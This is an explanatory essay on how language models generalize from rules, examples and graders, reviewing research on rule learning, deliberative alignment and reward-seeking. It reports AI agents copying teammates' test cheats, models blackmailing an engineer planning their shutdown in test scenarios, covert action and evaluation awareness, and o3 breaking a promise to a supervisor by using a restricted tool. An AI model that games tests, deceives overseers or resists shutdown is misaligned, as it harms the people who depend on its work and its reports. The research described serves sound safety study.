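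Vaid looked for a sign of this inference inside Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe trained to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale where an agent working alone scored 0 and an agent told that it could cheat scored 1, an agent that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49. An agent that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so the label may have added little.

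But it would have been a poor inference. Given the information the agents had, acceptance meant only that the code had passed the visible tests, not that anyone had approved of cheating. Another version of the file included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. This should have made it clear that the rule was still in force, yet 68% of the agents cheated, compared with 96% without the line.

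The agents may instead have been copying what was normal in their team. This explains why cheating spread without any labels, and why agents cheated more after seeing several accepted cheats than after seeing one. It doesn't explain why agents also copied a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. Seventy-two of 84 did so, compared with 84 of 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate. In a separate experiment, some agents cheated even though honesty was the norm in their team. They cheated 14% of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail, while agents that saw an empty file never cheated.

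These two results suggest that the agents were also trying to pass the tests, and that a teammate's cheat showed them a way to do it. Signs of approval made the agents more willing to cheat, but many cheated without them. Under each of these explanations, the written rule was too weak to determine what the agents did. A tester could measure how much the rule still influenced them by showing the accepted cheat to agents with the ban in their instructions and to agents without it.

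Not every model responds this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

If the shop's agent can read a log of earlier refunds, the owner should test how it responds to a mistake in the log, such as a refund approved on day 40. The owner can send the day-34 request with that entry in the log, with the entry marked as reversed, and without the entry. If the agent grants the refund when the entry is marked as reversed but refuses it when the entry is absent, the owner should delete mistakes from the log instead of marking them as reversed.

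## How training decides what a model learns from a rule

Developers often train a model to follow a rule by giving it examples, but almost any set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose the shop trains its refund model on past decisions in which staff approved early requests and refused late ones, and few of the late customers had a good excuse. The model could learn the 30-day limit, or that customers with good excuses get refunds. What it learns depends partly on which combinations of timing and excuse appear in the examples, and partly on the model itself.

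### Naming a green circle

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) adapted a method from psychology to separate learning a rule from judging by resemblance. A learner sees coloured shapes with invented names and has to work out that green objects are daxes and purple ones are feps, whatever their shape. It then has to name a green circle, which is never among the examples. The researchers compared three sets of examples.

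| Condition | Daxes | Feps |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond | purple circle |
| Zero shot | green diamond | purple diamond |
| Partial exposure | green diamond | purple diamond, purple circle |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well. The green circle has the dax's colour and the fep's shape, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers. People tend to go by shape and call it a fep.

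In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle. The green circle resembles the dax in colour but doesn't resemble either example in shape, so a learner that uses the colour rule and one that goes by resemblance will both say "dax". This condition tests whether the learner has noticed colour and can handle a new shape.

Partial exposure adds a purple circle. This shouldn't affect a learner that uses the colour rule, because the new example fits the rule. But a learner that goes by resemblance now has a reason to say "fep", since the green circle shares its shape with one of the feps. The measure is therefore

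exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

A learner that uses the rule scores 0, while one that goes purely by resemblance and has no preference between colour and shape would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on points in a plane, with the two coordinates in place of colour and shape. A linear model, which can only separate the classes with a straight line, had a bias of zero. A Gaussian process, which labels a new point mainly by its closeness to the training points, had a high bias, and the bias grew when only very close points counted. Neural networks had biases between these two, and making a small network larger made it rely more on resemblance to the training points.

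They then trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" in the role of shape. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews that did. When it had also seen the word in training reviews of the opposite sentiment, its accuracy on the same kind of test review fell to 30.1%, a bias of 0.54. Part of this drop came from a preference for the easier feature, since the network also relied heavily on "film" in the cue-conflict condition. But in another experiment, on photos of faces, the bias remained above zero after the researchers accounted for which feature was easier to learn.

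Extra data can therefore make a model worse even when every label is correct. Researchers trained a network to classify whether a photo showed a man, using no photos of blond men. It classified blond men correctly 60% of the time when the training photos included blond women, and 75% when the researchers removed those women.

### Why the correlation is not enough

One might expect to predict such errors from the correlation between the irrelevant feature and the answer. Suppose there are equal numbers of daxes and feps, and that a share a of the feps and a share b of the daxes are circles. The correlation between being a circle and being a fep is then

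ρ = (a − b) / (2√(m(1 − m))), where m = (a + b)/2

With partial exposure, half of the feps and none of the daxes are circles, which gives 0.58. A set in which 82.5% of the feps and 25% of the daxes are circles also gives 0.58. But when Dasgupta and colleagues trained their photo networks on the equivalent of the second set, accuracy on the test combination was close to the zero-shot level.

The likely reason is that a quarter of the daxes in the other set are green circles, so the network has already seen the combination used in the test. Any set with the same correlation and equal numbers of each name must include some green circles, unless it has the same proportions as partial exposure. The correlation measures how strongly the irrelevant feature goes with an answer, but not whether the examples include the case that would correct the mistake.

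The same applies to the shop's records. Two sets of past decisions might show the same correlation between good excuses and approvals, while only one includes late customers whom the staff refused despite good excuses. A model learns the limit from those refusals. Song and colleagues deliberately supplied such examples in the matched pairs they used to train guard models.

### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

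A model can learn from examples in its prompt as well as from training examples, which change its parameters, or weights. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues used the partial-exposure test to compare these two kinds of learning in small transformers.

In the test of learning in the weights, each kind of item had a fixed label throughout training, and the transformers then labelled the missing combination entirely by the rule. In the test of learning from the prompt, transformers were trained on sequences whose labels changed every time, so they could find the right label only from the 12 labelled examples before the question. Given partial-exposure examples in the prompt, these transformers chose each of the two competing labels equally often, as a learner that goes by resemblance would.

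Language models behaved differently when Chan and colleagues described the items to them in words for colours and shapes, with nonsense words as labels. A 70-billion-parameter model had some preference for colour whatever the examples showed, so they measured how much more often it used the predictive feature than it used that same feature in a control where colour and shape were equally predictive. By this measure, the model partly used the rule, a 7-billion-parameter model used it less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly used it at all.

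Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to use rules from the prompt because language contains many patterns that depend on one feature and ignore the rest. They trained a small transformer on sequences it could solve only by using a rule, and it then used rules from the prompt. This shows that training can have this effect, but not that ordinary text had the same effect on large models.

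Later work supports the result about prompts better than the result about weights. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) found that tiny transformers fell back on memorization however the prompt presented the information, and counts this as support for Chan and colleagues' account rather than as an independent finding. The evidence on learning in the weights is mixed. Dasgupta's review and photo networks also learned in their weights, but relied on resemblance. In 2024 Yi Hu and colleagues removed whole blocks of neighbouring sums from the training data of transformers about the size of GPT-2, and found that the models answered from similar cases instead of using the rule of arithmetic.

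The type of rule may explain some of the disagreement. Chan's transformers could succeed by attending to one of two equally clear features, while addition depends on every digit. So training a model on examples, instead of putting them in the prompt, does not guarantee that it will learn the rule behind them.

### Training on the text of the rules

All these learners had to infer the rule from examples, and until 2024 most safety training worked the same way. That year Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which also trains a model on the content of the rules. First, the model receives a request with the relevant safety rules and writes a chain of thought that refers to them before answering. A second model, also given the rules, selects the good responses. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the requests and the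 selected chains of thought and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers against the rules, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A model trained this way often writes out the relevant rule before it answers, and the answer can then depend on that text. This is closer to rule-following as Hahn and Chater describe it, but a model can recite a rule without using it, so the method needs the same tests as any other.

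In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to teach OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles against covert action. Covert action includes secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

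A fall that large in unfamiliar situations is good evidence that the training taught more than a set of familiar answers. However, the models' reasoning often showed that they recognized the evaluations as tests. Schoen and colleagues also found that making the models more aware of being tested reduced covert actions, and making them less aware increased covert actions. A recognized test is another kind of agreement case, because obeying the principles and satisfying the tester call for the same action. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use, and the 0.4% doesn't show how much.

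### The case for reasons over rules

A developer can also teach a model why a rule exists. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, a training document that sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) described this as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list.

Anthropic grants in the constitution that rules make a model more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for a user to argue away. But nobody can write rules for every situation, and a model that applies a rule rigidly can do harm where the rule no longer serves its purpose. Anthropic also worries that a model learns broader lessons from narrow rules. If a model must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, it may learn that it is the kind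 of assistant that puts protecting itself first. The constitution limits absolute prohibitions to a few extreme cases, such as helping to make biological weapons.

If the refund model represents the 30-day limit, it should handle unfamiliar stories correctly, but it may also refuse a parcel that the customer posted on day 25 and the shop's own courier delivered on day 33. The airline checker that insisted on the single word "yes" made this kind of mistake. A model with good judgement would accept the parcel, but the owner can't easily predict which other excuses it would accept.

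Dasgupta and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in simpler learners. A learner that relies on resemblance does badly on new combinations, while one that applies the same rule everywhere can go wrong when the data has many rare exceptions.

Judgement in this sense is different from following plausibility, although either might lead the model to refund the late present on day 34. A model that uses judgement represents the purpose of the limit and bases its answer on it. A tester could check for this by keeping the limit and the request the same and changing the stated reason for the limit. If the limit exists because customers used to wear clothes for a month and return them, an unopened present is a reasonable exception. If it exists because the supplier takes nothing back after 30 days, refunding the present costs the shop as much as refunding any other late return. A model that approves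 the refund in both cases is probably responding to the sad story.

### Experiments with reasons and examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on good conduct with training on the reasons for it. The tests put a model in a fictional organization, gave it a strong goal and offered it an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut the model down. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three such tests, after different kinds of further training.

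| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with better reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The AI behaved well in all the training scenarios behind the second, third and fourth rows. To get better reasoning, the researchers generated the responses with added instructions in the prompt, such as to work within established norms and be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. These responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave.

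The advice in the last row is the most interesting case because it is so unlike the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. A model that had learned to recognize a type of scenario would have gained little from them. The model trained on them also did best of the experimental models on a broader automated assessment of misconduct.

It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the added instructions could also have changed what the AI did instead of misbehaving, for example by leading it to report a problem openly. In the advice experiment, much of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. The unrevised responses were written under a prompt that already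 encouraged agreement with the constitution, and they presumably gave reasons too. So the quality of the reasons, or their agreement with the constitution, seems to matter more than whether the examples include reasons at all.

The experiments also show the limits of training on cases that resemble the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it then almost never resorted to blackmail in the evaluation. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, though the two models differ in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4, before any of this extra training, behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. No ethical rule depends on the AI's name, so Claude Sonnet 4's good conduct must have depended partly on recognizing the character it had learned to play.

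Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The best mixture reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, but models that recalled its content better also blackmailed less often. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because training on more documents could have improved both recall and behavior.

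Anthropic describes a related method, called model spec midtraining, in which a model reads documents about its intended principles before it sees examples of good conduct. The method is meant to address the green circle problem, where examples alone don't determine how the model should generalize. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models trained this way kept to the intended values better, including in situations their training didn't cover.

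### When the model follows the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, instead of learning to obey the rule. Both strategies produce the same behaviour and score well as long as the grader correctly rewards obeying the rule. A model that has learned to do what the grader rewards will even pass a conflict case, provided it predicts that a grader would reward the unusual answer.

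In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these strategies by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, much as the Othello researchers changed a model's representation of the board. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

The researchers trained the model further on invented articles, textbooks and news reports that presented the grader's preference as an established fact. They could have put the preference in the prompt, but a capable model might treat it as false or detect a test. In one trial, a model detected the contrast between grader and user and chose the user's side because it predicted that the real graders would reward that.

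Teaching a model only what graders like wouldn't show whether it is trying to please them. If it reads that graders like one style of code and begins to write in that style, it may instead have concluded that users like the style, or it may just have the style in mind after reading so much about it. So the documents give graders and users opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learns the reverse.

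grader gap = share of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − share of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

Both copies read about both styles, so familiarity alone should affect them equally. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

To validate the measure, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version most clearly favored the party it had been trained to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

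They then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In their coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow with training. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, stayed comparatively flat, so the later copies had not just become more responsive to anything they read about authorities.

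The most serious result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other taught the reverse. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise, each based on about 300 attempts.

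| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% rate is close to the late copy's rate before it read any documents. Believing that graders reward finishing therefore added little to its dishonesty, while believing the opposite removed most of it. This may be because the model already expected graders to reward finished tasks. A fixed habit of finishing tasks could explain the high starting rate, but not the fall to 9%, because the documents in that condition said that leadership wanted the task finished.

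*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), the full paper on these experiments, notes that the documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general. Both sets lowered the early copy's rate of broken promises well below its starting point. A general effect like this would affect the individual rates more than the difference between them. The results also don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

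The finding may not hold for every model trained this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the model may have learned too little about graders for beliefs about them to affect its behavior. Neither experiment can show which explanation is correct.

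### What more varied training selects for

When a model learns the wrong lesson, the usual remedy is to vary its training. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations where the tools were of no use, and the model's behaviour in their tests improved faster. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, likewise found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour in areas the training hadn't covered.

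But variety may also encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis and supports it with a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

Training in more environments may favor strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a model attempts 10,000 tasks, split evenly among its training environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward on 1,000 tasks. With 1,000 environments, it can earn reward on only 10. A strategy that works everywhere, as seeking reward might, can earn reward on all 10,000 in both cases. Arguments like this one are still mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common,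 so that researchers can compare and test them.

Obeying a written rule also works in many environments, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that training on varied environments is bad for rule-following. Variety should weaken narrow habits, such as refusing whenever a request contains the word "kill". But it can't teach a model to follow the rule rather than the grader if both strategies earn the same reward in every environment. Where the grader makes mistakes, following the grader earns more, so adding environments with faulty graders would strengthen that strategy.

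The rewards therefore have to agree with the rule. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods, which teach a model the reasons for good conduct, would stop it from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.
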